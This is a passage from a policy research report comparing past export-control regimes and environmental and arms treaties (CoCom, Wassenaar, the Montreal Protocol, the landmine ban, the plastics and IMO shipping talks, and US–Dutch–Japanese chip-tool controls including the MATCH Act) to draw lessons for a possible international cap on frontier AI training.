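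Washington thus got tighter controls from Japan and Norway five years after it had failed to stop the pipeline equipment. This was perhaps mainly because both governments had agreed to the rule their companies broke, so defending the companies would have meant disowning CoCom and their own export laws. European governments in 1982 were defending contracts that their laws allowed, against a rule they had never accepted. Quieter submarines also threatened every NATO navy, whereas Western Europe wanted the gas.

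The penalties were also easier to sustain in the Toshiba case because they fell mainly on two corporate groups, and Toshiba sold a great deal in the United States. Japan's reliance on American protection probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because West Germany was just as dependent in 1982 and still defied Washington. Governments also didn't always retreat after breaking an agreed rule. Paris defended the French sales by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

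### Wassenaar and the controls adopted around it

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. Members agree by consensus on a common list of arms and dual-use goods, but the arrangement names no target country, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. China is not a member, and all 42 members would have to agree to admit it, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

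Members also have no procedure for expelling Russia, as CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains. Since 2022 Russia has used the consensus rule to block several major additions to the list. Other members responded by putting similar controls into national law. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists these steps for 2024:

| Month | State | Goods or legal change |
|---|---|---|
| February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
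| March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) |
| June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| July | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
| August | Spain | Stricter rules on dual-use technologies |
| August | Australia | Updated strategic goods list |
| September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors, additive manufacturing |
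| September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| September | Finland | New law on dual-use exports |
| October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

The American rule encouraged other countries to adopt equivalent controls by offering those that did a licence exception covering 24 technologies. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of them. Access to American technology therefore partly served the same purpose as aid had in 1950, without anyone having to threaten a cut-off.

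National lists left gaps inside the European Union because a company could move goods freely from a member state that controlled them to one that didn't, then export them from there. In May 2024, EU ministers committed to finding a legal way to adopt the blocked controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Commission added many of the items to the common EU list on 8 September 2025, including quantum technology, chipmaking and testing equipment, and advanced computing circuits. Britain brought its regulations broadly into line in December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

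Russia's veto delayed a common rule and made controls less uniform for a time, but it had little other effect. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that governments kept using the arrangement to discuss controls that they later adopted outside it. The veto's effect was limited partly because a Wassenaar listing had never required members to refuse a sale, but more because Russia had no advanced chipmaking tools that others wanted. If the Netherlands or Japan had refused to adopt controls on such tools, the other members could not have made up for that with their own national laws.

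### What carries over to AI

CoCom worked under unusually favourable conditions. Its members belonged to alliances organised against the Soviet Union, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of their trade. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. They expect today's coalition to be harder to hold together and advise against a formal new CoCom because it would force these states to choose sides.

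A shared enemy did not always make allies stricter, however. Mastanduno found that Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which were exposed to Soviet attack, were especially wary of economic warfare. South Korea and Taiwan could be cautious towards China for a similar reason.

The United States can also enforce its export controls more strongly than it could in 1982, when European factories were able to complete and ship pipeline equipment despite the American ban. A firm such as ASML would find that much harder because it needs a continuing supply of American components. The pipeline case may therefore overstate how easily a supplier state could defy the United States today, although punishing several allies at once is probably no less damaging politically than it was then.

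Like sanctions, CoCom is a weaker guide to a limit on training, because its members restricted sales to an adversary and not their own research. CoCom's exceptions procedure may still be relevant, because Scher and colleagues would require approval for medium-sized training runs. The United States and China would presumably submit most of the requests, as American computer firms did in CoCom. If approval required unanimity, each could hold up the other's projects, and other members would have the same reason the French had to suspect that a security objection was really about competition.

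## Treaty negotiations in other fields where producer states objected

Treaties on pollution and weapons are closer to a cap on AI training than CoCom was, because in them governments limit what their own industries or armies may do. Producer states usually take part in the negotiations and often object. They eventually accepted limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but many stayed outside the ban on landmines. So far, they have prevented limits on plastic production and a price on emissions from shipping.

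### Lead states and veto states

In their textbook *Global Environmental Politics*, Pamela Chasek, David Downie and Janet Welsh Brown sort governments by their role in a negotiation. A lead state proposes a strong agreement and tries to win others over. A supporting state backs that proposal. A swing state asks for a concession in return for joining, but not one that would make the agreement ineffective. A veto state opposes the agreement or tries to weaken it until it would achieve little. They argue that on most environmental issues, a few states matter so much to the problem that an agreement would fail without them, whatever the voting rule.

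A veto state can drop its opposition or even become a lead state. West Germany resisted controls on cross-border air pollution until the early 1980s, when its own forests appeared to be dying, and then became a lead state. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling after the United States threatened to cut its access to fish in American waters, although it continued whaling under an exemption for scientific research. Lead states can also pay a veto state to join, or write the agreement without it.

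Researchers can use the labels "veto state" and "swing state" to predict the outcome of talks only if they assign them beforehand, for instance from each state's share of production. Calling a state a veto state after talks fail, or a swing state after it signs, only describes what happened.

| Negotiation | Main producers and other objectors | Decision rule | What objectors did | Result by December 2026 |
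|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985–1990 | European Community, Japan, Soviet Union; later India and China | Consensus on the text; two-thirds vote possible on later cuts | Resisted deep cuts and won a slower schedule | Every UN member joined; CFC production almost ended |
| Landmines, 1996–1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Two-thirds vote among supporters of a ban | Stayed out | About 160 members; major producers outside |
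| Plastics, since 2022 | United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers | Consensus in practice | Refused production limits and resisted voting | No treaty |
| Shipping emissions, since 2025 | United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers; Liberia and Panama as ship registries | Two-thirds vote | Pressed supporters and won delays | Not adopted; weaker draft under discussion |

### Ozone: producers who came to accept a limit

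Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In the 1970s scientists linked CFCs to damage to the ozone layer, and the United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. By the mid-1980s the European Community made over 40% of the world's CFCs and exported about a third of its output. It wanted only a cap on production capacity, while the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts.

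The Community's resistance weakened partly because West Germany and some smaller members disagreed with Britain and France. Industry also changed its position. In 1986 DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, publicly supported international limits. It thought it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A producer that expects to sell the replacement loses less from a limit, and may gain if its rivals are further behind in developing their own.

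In September 1987 negotiators agreed in Montreal to freeze consumption and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Producers won some flexibility. According to the consolidated text in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a country could exceed its production limit by up to 15% of the 1986 level to supply developing countries or to let parties concentrate production in fewer plants. But the 50% cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise. Opponents therefore needed a large majority to stop it, much as opponents of the snapback sanctions on Iran needed a Security Council resolution.

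The protocol also put countries that stayed outside it at a trade disadvantage. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties a year after it took effect. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-parties and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The accounting rules further discouraged exports to non-parties. The original text, published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 therefore consumed 80. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If this country's 30 tonnes went to non-parties, its consumption would count as 110, and it would have to cut more at home.

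The trade ban became more effective as more countries joined the treaty, because outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. South Korea, whose exporters of cars and electronics stood to lose markets, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the rules.

The Montreal Protocol's minimum-participation clause protected early members from bearing the costs alone. UNEP's *Article 16* gives the threshold as 11 ratifications from parties that represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. States that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the protocol from taking effect. A 90% threshold would have reassured early members more, but it would have let any state with slightly over a tenth of consumption do the same. Enough states ratified in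 time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989.

India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs per person but expected to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members also created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $240 million if India and China both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol's ban on trade with non-members also threatened their exports, so it is hard to say how much the fund influenced their decisions.

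In 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and they later brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol* allows a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if attempts at consensus fail, and the new limits bind members that voted against them. So although producers had weakened the 1987 text, they had not gained a lasting veto over stricter cuts.

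### Landmines: a treaty without the main producers

In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines. They worked by consensus, and several military powers opposed a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. States that supported a ban negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

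The United States took part in the negotiations for the mine ban treaty but wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to delay some obligations for years. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out. The objecting states could not control the treaty's text, but they kept their mines because they did not join.

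More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners, now lists about a dozen. Treaty members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines, and open trade has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Some non-members also changed their behaviour, though not always because of the treaty. The United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992.

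Russia's invasion of Ukraine reversed some of this progress. Russia laid mines on a large scale, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Recorded casualties worldwide rose to about 6,000 that year. By early 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, had left the treaty. As long as members thought they could defend themselves without mines, they accepted a ban that did not bind Russia.

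### Plastics: oil producers and the consensus rule

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on the full life cycle of plastic, including its production, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. The negotiating committee's draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other states contested that rule in 2023. The committee left the dispute unresolved and in practice has sought consensus on the treaty's content.

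A supposedly final round of talks on a plastic pollution treaty ended without agreement in Busan, South Korea, in December 2024. In Geneva in August 2025, the chair offered a draft without limits on production, which many governments rejected. A revised draft also failed to win consensus, and the talks collapsed after running past their deadline. *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* (Millard, 2026) reports that the chair resigned that October and that 156 countries met in February 2026 to replace him. Kuwait, Iran and Russia asked for more time to find a candidate everyone could accept. After hours without progress, the countries voted and elected Julio Cordano of Chile.

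Some campaigners hoped the committee would now vote on the treaty as well. But in December 2026 Cordano gave negotiators a paper with possible wording to exclude plastic production, or just the amount produced, from the treaty. It also states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The paper is only a guide for negotiators, who will meet again in Nairobi in March 2027, but it gives objectors wording they could use to remove the other side's main demand.

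A vote might not have secured that demand. If the same 156 countries voted on the treaty, a two-thirds majority would be 104, slightly more than the group that wants action on production. The countries in that group could instead write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did. It would leave out some of the largest plastic producers, so it would do little about total production unless its members also restricted plastic imports from non-members.

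### Shipping: a vote that supporters did not take

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can adopt rules by vote. Its proposed net-zero framework would limit the emissions intensity of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping. In April 2025, 63 states voted to move the framework forward and 16 voted against it. Formal adoption that October required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. The rules would then take effect unless enough states objected, a procedure called tacit acceptance.

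*US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (Mcarthur, 2025) reports that four days before the October session opened, the US government said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures against supporters. WORLD's *"Hard NO." Rubio slams UN plan for maritime carbon tax* reports that the government also mentioned port fees, commercial restrictions and sanctions. A letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott urged the administration to use trade negotiations already under way with many of the supporters. Delegates also split over whether to replace tacit acceptance with a requirement for explicit approval, according to Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships.

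On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported 57 votes for the motion, 49 against and 21 abstentions, including Greece, Cyprus and Japan. At least 14 of the 63 states that had supported the framework in April therefore did not vote against the delay. China had publicly favoured the framework but voted for the delay, according to the London Maritime Academy, a training company. Some delegates told Argus that "outside pressures" mattered more than concerns about the text. These delegates had reason to blame pressure rather than their own governments, but the American threats could well explain why support fell so quickly.

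The adjournment needed only a simple majority and let undecided governments avoid choosing a side. Supporters also had reasons to be wary of a narrow win. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains that the IMO usually seeks consensus, and that states with over half of registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing. Liberia and Panama, which both opposed the framework, together register around 30% of the world's tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. Small states that register many ships can therefore have far more influence through written objections than in a vote.

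Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that the two sides were still similar in size in May 2026, when states agreed to keep negotiating from the framework. After a later round, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported central pricing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. If so, supporters may have had enough votes to adopt the framework. But on 30 November the IMO gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to its regular committee, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

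According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the committee instead approved a weaker outline for further talks. The outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would split in two at an unspecified date. It also lets companies that miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping projects, which might earn them a return, instead of paying into the fund. The idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The measures would now start in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Most countries still supported the framework's core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but the objectors have delayed and weakened the framework without defeating it.

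### When objectors lost, and cases that do not fit

Substitutes helped to end resistance in the ozone talks, where DuPont could profit from a new chemical that did much the same job as CFCs. An army has to trust any substitute in a war, however, and substitutes did not bring the United States into the landmine treaty. President Clinton said in 1998 that the country would join by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives. The United States already had mines that destroy themselves after a set time, but the treaty bans those too, and President George W. Bush abandoned the goal of joining in 2004.

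Trade bans on non-parties do not always work either. The 1989 Basel Convention generally forbids its members to trade hazardous waste with non-members. The United States never ratified it, but still trades waste with members because the convention allows separate agreements that meet certain standards. In the shipping talks, a major opponent threatened to restrict supporters' access to its market. Trade pressure therefore helps the side whose markets and products the other side needs most, which may be the objectors.

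Compensation works best for states that object mainly to the cost and would receive the money. The shipping framework had a fund, but it was not meant to pay oil exporters for lost sales, and President Trump attacked it as a new bureaucracy. Broader evidence on aid is mixed. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* (Campbell, Marrs et al., 2019) examines ratifications of global environmental treaties between 1972 and 2000. In a conventional statistical model, assistance for developing states was associated with about 2.3 times the odds of ratification in a given year. In a model that also accounted for how states influence one another, the coefficient was about two-thirds smaller and not statistically significant. These results are correlations, and they cover whether states joined a treaty, not how much it required.

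The landmine treaty could go ahead because its decision rule did not require the objectors' consent. The IMO had such a rule too, but supporters of the shipping framework did not use it. Even a successful vote may change little. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its members had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas most members of the landmine treaty could reduce the harm from mines by giving up their own. Proceeding without objectors is useful mainly when the remaining states can achieve something by themselves.

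### What four negotiations can establish

The ozone treaty alone shows that major producers cannot always prevent a strict limit, and the shipping talks show that a voting rule does not guarantee that the majority will get its way. But four cases are too few to show how often objectors succeed or which of the four conditions matters most, because the conditions can be present or absent in 16 combinations and four negotiations cover at most four of them. In the ozone talks, several conditions also appeared within a few years of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate.

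The plastics and shipping talks are not fully independent cases, because the United States and Saudi Arabia have been prominent objectors in both. Looking only at negotiations that took place also introduces bias, because producers may have prevented other talks from starting, which would leave little public evidence.

### How a limit on training differs from a limit on a substance

A tonne of CFCs does roughly the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it escapes, so the ozone treaty could achieve most of its aim while a few countries stayed outside. By contrast, a single outsider with enough chips could defeat a cap meant to prevent a particular kind of AI model.

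Cheating on a training limit could also be harder to detect. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals. Others later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. A hidden training run leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would have to rely on electricity use, chip sales and access to data centres. They would need the suspected state's cooperation to get some of this evidence.

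Finding a substitute may also be harder for frontier AI than it was for CFCs. Households would accept any chemical that kept food cold, but a government seeking an advantage over its rivals wants the most capable model, so a less capable one would not meet its needs. Smaller models may still satisfy many businesses. A chipmaker might also come to favour limits if they required monitored hardware that it could supply before its competitors, as DuPont hoped to do with replacements for CFCs.

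A ban on trade with non-members would work better for chips and chipmaking tools than for models, because customs officers can stop a lithography machine, but people can use a model over the internet or copy its weights. The states that supply the hardware would have to join. If the United States and the Netherlands stayed out, the members would be the ones cut off from supply.

Compensation would also have to be much larger. The ozone fund had at most $240 million for its first three years, whereas losing all its business in China could cost ASML alone about €5.0 billion in gross profit a year. A training cap might cost more, and a possible lead in AI is hard to price.

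A minimum-participation clause based on computing capacity would probably let the United States prevent an agreement from taking effect, because it very likely has more than a third of the world's AI capacity. Negotiators would also have to choose a year in which to measure capacity. The ozone negotiators used 1986, the year before they signed, so that countries could not raise their allowances by increasing production during the final talks. Computing capacity grows much faster than CFC production did. If it doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, a limit based on capacity two years earlier would require states to give up about 94% of what they had. A limit based on a future year would encourage them to build as much as they could before then.

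## Interviews and documents on chip-tool controls: what the Netherlands and Japan could refuse

Supplier states have already negotiated over one restriction that directly affects frontier AI. The United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to help keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China, and some of the officials involved have since described the talks in interviews. A future AI restriction would probably involve the same states, machines and laws. But like sanctions and CoCom, these talks were about denying goods to a rival, not about capping everyone's training.

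### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

The de minimis rule is one of two main ways the United States claims authority over goods made abroad. Under this rule, US export law normally covers a foreign product bound for China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for €60 million and contains €9 million of controlled American parts. Its US share is 15%, so the manufacturer needs no American licence under this rule. If Washington lowers the threshold to zero for that kind of machine, any controlled American part brings it under US law.

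The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is a product of American technology. The goods need not contain any American parts. Most chip designers use American software, so a broad version of the rule can cover almost any machine with modern chips. Washington used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that year.

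The United States has also succeeded without either rule. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Washington could not block the sale directly because the machine's American content was below the threshold, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by the partisan newsletter amuse on X. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead took the matter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse after seeing an American intelligence assessment.

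### From October 2022 to December 2024

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of 11 types of American equipment for making advanced chips. It then asked allies to adopt equivalent controls. President Biden raised DUV immersion machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and the Dutch and American governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. Japan reached an understanding with Washington at about the same time.

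Both allies wrote their controls as national rules that did not name China. The Dutch government told parliament in a letter on 8 March 2023 that it was preparing "country-neutral" measures (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house, lists avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies and preserving Dutch technological leadership among the aims of Dutch policy. In March, Japan announced licensing rules for 23 types of equipment, which took effect on 23 July. They covered tools for cleaning, coating, etching and inspecting wafers as well as lithography, so they affected more of Japan's toolmakers than a rule on lithography alone would have.

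The Dutch and American rules sorted immersion machines by overlay, which measures how precisely a machine aligns a new circuit pattern with the one below it. Lower values mean more precise alignment. The table follows Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an interview study of the US–Dutch negotiations.

| Date | Government | Measure | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Export licence for overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i |
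| October 2023 | United States | Zero de minimis threshold for overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the machine is for advanced chip production | NXT:1970i, 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Export licence for the same range | NXT:1970i, 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | New foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools | Machines re-exported from third countries |

The October 2023 rule put two Dutch machines under American licensing. That requirement stopped applying when the Netherlands adopted its own controls on the machines a year later, and ASML told its shareholders that the Dutch government would now handle the licences. The Dutch regained authority over the machines by adopting roughly the policy Washington wanted.

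### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan, who signs the study with only a first name, is a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard and previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. The study previews a forthcoming paper. Dylan spent a few weeks researching the negotiations and interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials, then coded their answers to questions such as whether the Netherlands would have acted without US pressure.

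The study treats ASML as a "most likely" case. Few middle powers have a stronger chokepoint, so if ASML gave the Netherlands little influence, weaker chokepoints should give their owners even less. Dylan defines leverage as a smaller state's ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions, which stems from the risk that the smaller state will withhold its product.

Some evidence suggests that the Dutch had such leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, which disadvantaged them against foreign rivals and hurt Lam Research most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, publicly called this a "down payment" after allies said that the United States needed to have something at stake. A former official described it in an interview as a bet that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly. The American controls also addressed a Dutch complaint,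 since Chinese firms had been using American etching and deposition tools to compensate for their lack of EUV machines.

The Dutch also seemed to gain time. They imposed controls five months after the January deal, and in September 2023 they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

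Even the American rule of October 2023 may have suited the Dutch government in one respect, because the Dutch could tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice. A state that fears retaliation from a third country might prefer an imposed rule to one it adopts voluntarily. The state leading the restrictions may then have to offer more to get a voluntary agreement, or it may impose the rule with less resistance than it expected.

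Dylan finds this evidence weaker on closer examination. The United States would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the gap between the deal and the Dutch rules was not a later concession. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i in January 2024. The shipments had surprised the Dutch government too, which suggests some of the delay reflected ASML's commercial interests more than a deliberate national strategy.

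The interviews also support the view that the Dutch acted because of American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said the administration chose not to use it, though doing so would have been very easy. Several officials regretted not moving faster.

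The former US officials held back mainly because of the Biden administration's commitment to alliances. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to remove American components, which would reduce US influence later. None cited the risk of Dutch retaliation. Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on American components, research sites and chip design software. The Netherlands could hurt the United States badly by withholding EUV machines, but doing so would also endanger ASML, and Washington could escalate further in finance or security.

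Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions to have meaningful leverage:

- It controls a chokepoint that leading powers cannot easily replace.
- Losing access to that product would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand escalation for long enough, whether within the same supply chain or in other areas.

The Netherlands clearly meets only the condition about replacement. Taiwan probably comes closest to meeting the condition about relative cost, but it depends on American arms and so could hardly withstand escalation. Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection.

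### What the interviews leave open

The study covers one negotiation, under one American administration, and is not yet a finished paper. Former officials may also remember their choices in ways that reflect well on them. American negotiators have some reason to describe their restraint as generosity to an ally rather than caution, while Dutch officials have reason to emphasise how much they obtained.

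The officials' silence about retaliation is important but hard to interpret. They may have dismissed the risk because the Netherlands would have lost badly, as Dylan argues. But when they said they valued the alliance, they may also have been thinking of Dutch cooperation. An administration that wants an ally's help with the next round of controls, and help from its company's engineers in the meantime, has a practical reason not to coerce it. The worry that firms would remove American components is similar, because removing them would be a slow response by the supplier, even though no one would call it retaliation. Dylan's narrow definition of leverage therefore excludes some influence.

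The agreed timetable does not rule out Dutch leverage either. If the United States accepted a slow schedule in January 2023 because the Dutch insisted on it, the Dutch used their influence before the deal was made. Settling the question would require the deal's text or earlier drafts, and neither government has published the deal.

The Dutch did not stop the restriction, but its late start, the narrow scope of the early controls and the permitted shipments, whatever their causes, allowed China to build a substantial stock of DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of 340 or more, over twice as many as in late 2023. Chipmakers use some of these machines for AI processors, including Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, so the restrictions still hamper production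 considerably.

The "most likely" logic also has a weakness. ASML has an exceptionally strong market position, but it is also exceptionally exposed to the United States. A state with a weaker chokepoint but less exposure to US pressure might have more leverage than the Netherlands. China is the obvious example because of its position in refined minerals, although it is not a middle power.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

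There is less interview evidence of this kind for the other Asian and European suppliers, so the comparison must rely mostly on what governments and companies did. They aligned with American policy in different ways.

| State | Main step towards the US position | What it or its firms kept |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for immersion lithography, 2023 and 2024 | National licensing; servicing of machines in China |
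| Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment, 2023 | National licensing; servicing of machines in China |
| South Korea | Companies followed US rules; no equivalent controls on tools in 2023 | US permission to supply Korean-owned factories in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC followed US rules; Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC for export control in 2025 | US permission to supply TSMC's factory in Nanjing |

Washington's main new foreign direct product rule for chip tools, issued in December 2024, exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan but not from South Korea or Taiwan. This fits the prediction that chokepoint holders get better terms than other suppliers. But the Netherlands and Japan had adopted their own controls, so Washington may have exempted them for complying rather than because of their market power.

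South Korea's experience shows how Washington can influence a supplier through permissions. Samsung and SK Hynix need American equipment for their factories in China. The United States first gave them temporary exemptions and in 2023 replaced these with open-ended authorisations. In 2025 it announced it would withdraw them at the end of the year, then granted annual approvals for 2026. A company that must reapply every year has reason to avoid a dispute, and its government is less able to resist other American demands.

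Taiwan's government had little to refuse in the case of Huawei, because the American rule applied directly to TSMC's production. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department also told TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Taiwan kept its formal right to decide, but when it listed Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, TSMC was already subject to American restrictions on the most important sales.

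Japan is more like the Netherlands. It went along with controls on new sales but let its companies maintain machines already in China. Members of Congress later made that exception one of their main complaints.

The United States has also offered cooperation with fewer demands. Pax Silica, a grouping the State Department launched in December 2025, asks members to reduce excessive dependence in their technology supply chains and to invest together in areas such as minerals, chips and data centres. It also asks them to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue access or control by countries of concern. Its declaration is non-binding and sets no export thresholds or penalties. Japan and South Korea signed at the launch, while the Netherlands and Taiwan took part without signing.

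Joining Pax Silica therefore does not commit a supplier to any chip control. It may still make refusal more awkward, because a member that wants investment and trusted access to technology has more to lose from a dispute with the United States. The declaration does not call for members to limit their own AI training.

### The MATCH Act: copy the rule or have it imposed

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn the pattern of 2023 and 2024 into a legal deadline. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and amuse on X gives the vote as 36 to 8. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that China could not make its own chips without the tools and probably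 would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances MATCH Act*.

The House text as introduced, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), works in several steps:

1. US agencies identify the critical equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and ask allies to restrict them.
2. Allies have 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect. The agencies may extend this once, by up to 90 days, if allies are taking concrete steps.
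3. If an ally has not complied, the agencies must apply American controls to equipment exported from that country.
4. If the ally later adopts the controls, the agencies may lift the American ones, but must restore them if the ally weakens its rules.

The two periods total 240 days, which probably explains why Hindustan Times reports that allies have eight months while most accounts mention 150 days. The Senate version gives the administration more discretion at the third step. It requires American controls only if diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially harm national security, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

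The House text covers every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay, and several other kinds of equipment. Lawmakers have since removed a blanket ban on one of these, cryogenic etch tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The text sets the de minimis threshold at zero and covers machines that contain chips presumably designed or made with American technology. An ordinary chip could therefore bring a Dutch machine under US law. The act would expire after five years.

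The bill would also exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate from the countrywide ban. This matters to South Korea and Taiwan because the exemption would cover factories run by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Without it, more allied governments would probably have had a direct reason to oppose the bill.

### Why servicing matters

American toolmakers cannot legally service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. As introduced, the House bill would require licences for this servicing, which it defines to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training, and would direct officials to deny them.

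A ban on new sales would take time to have much effect. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+ expects yields in Chinese factories to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining the machines. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because many of the engineers who maintain them are local and could join Chinese companies. The factories would therefore probably struggle more with replacement parts than with labour.

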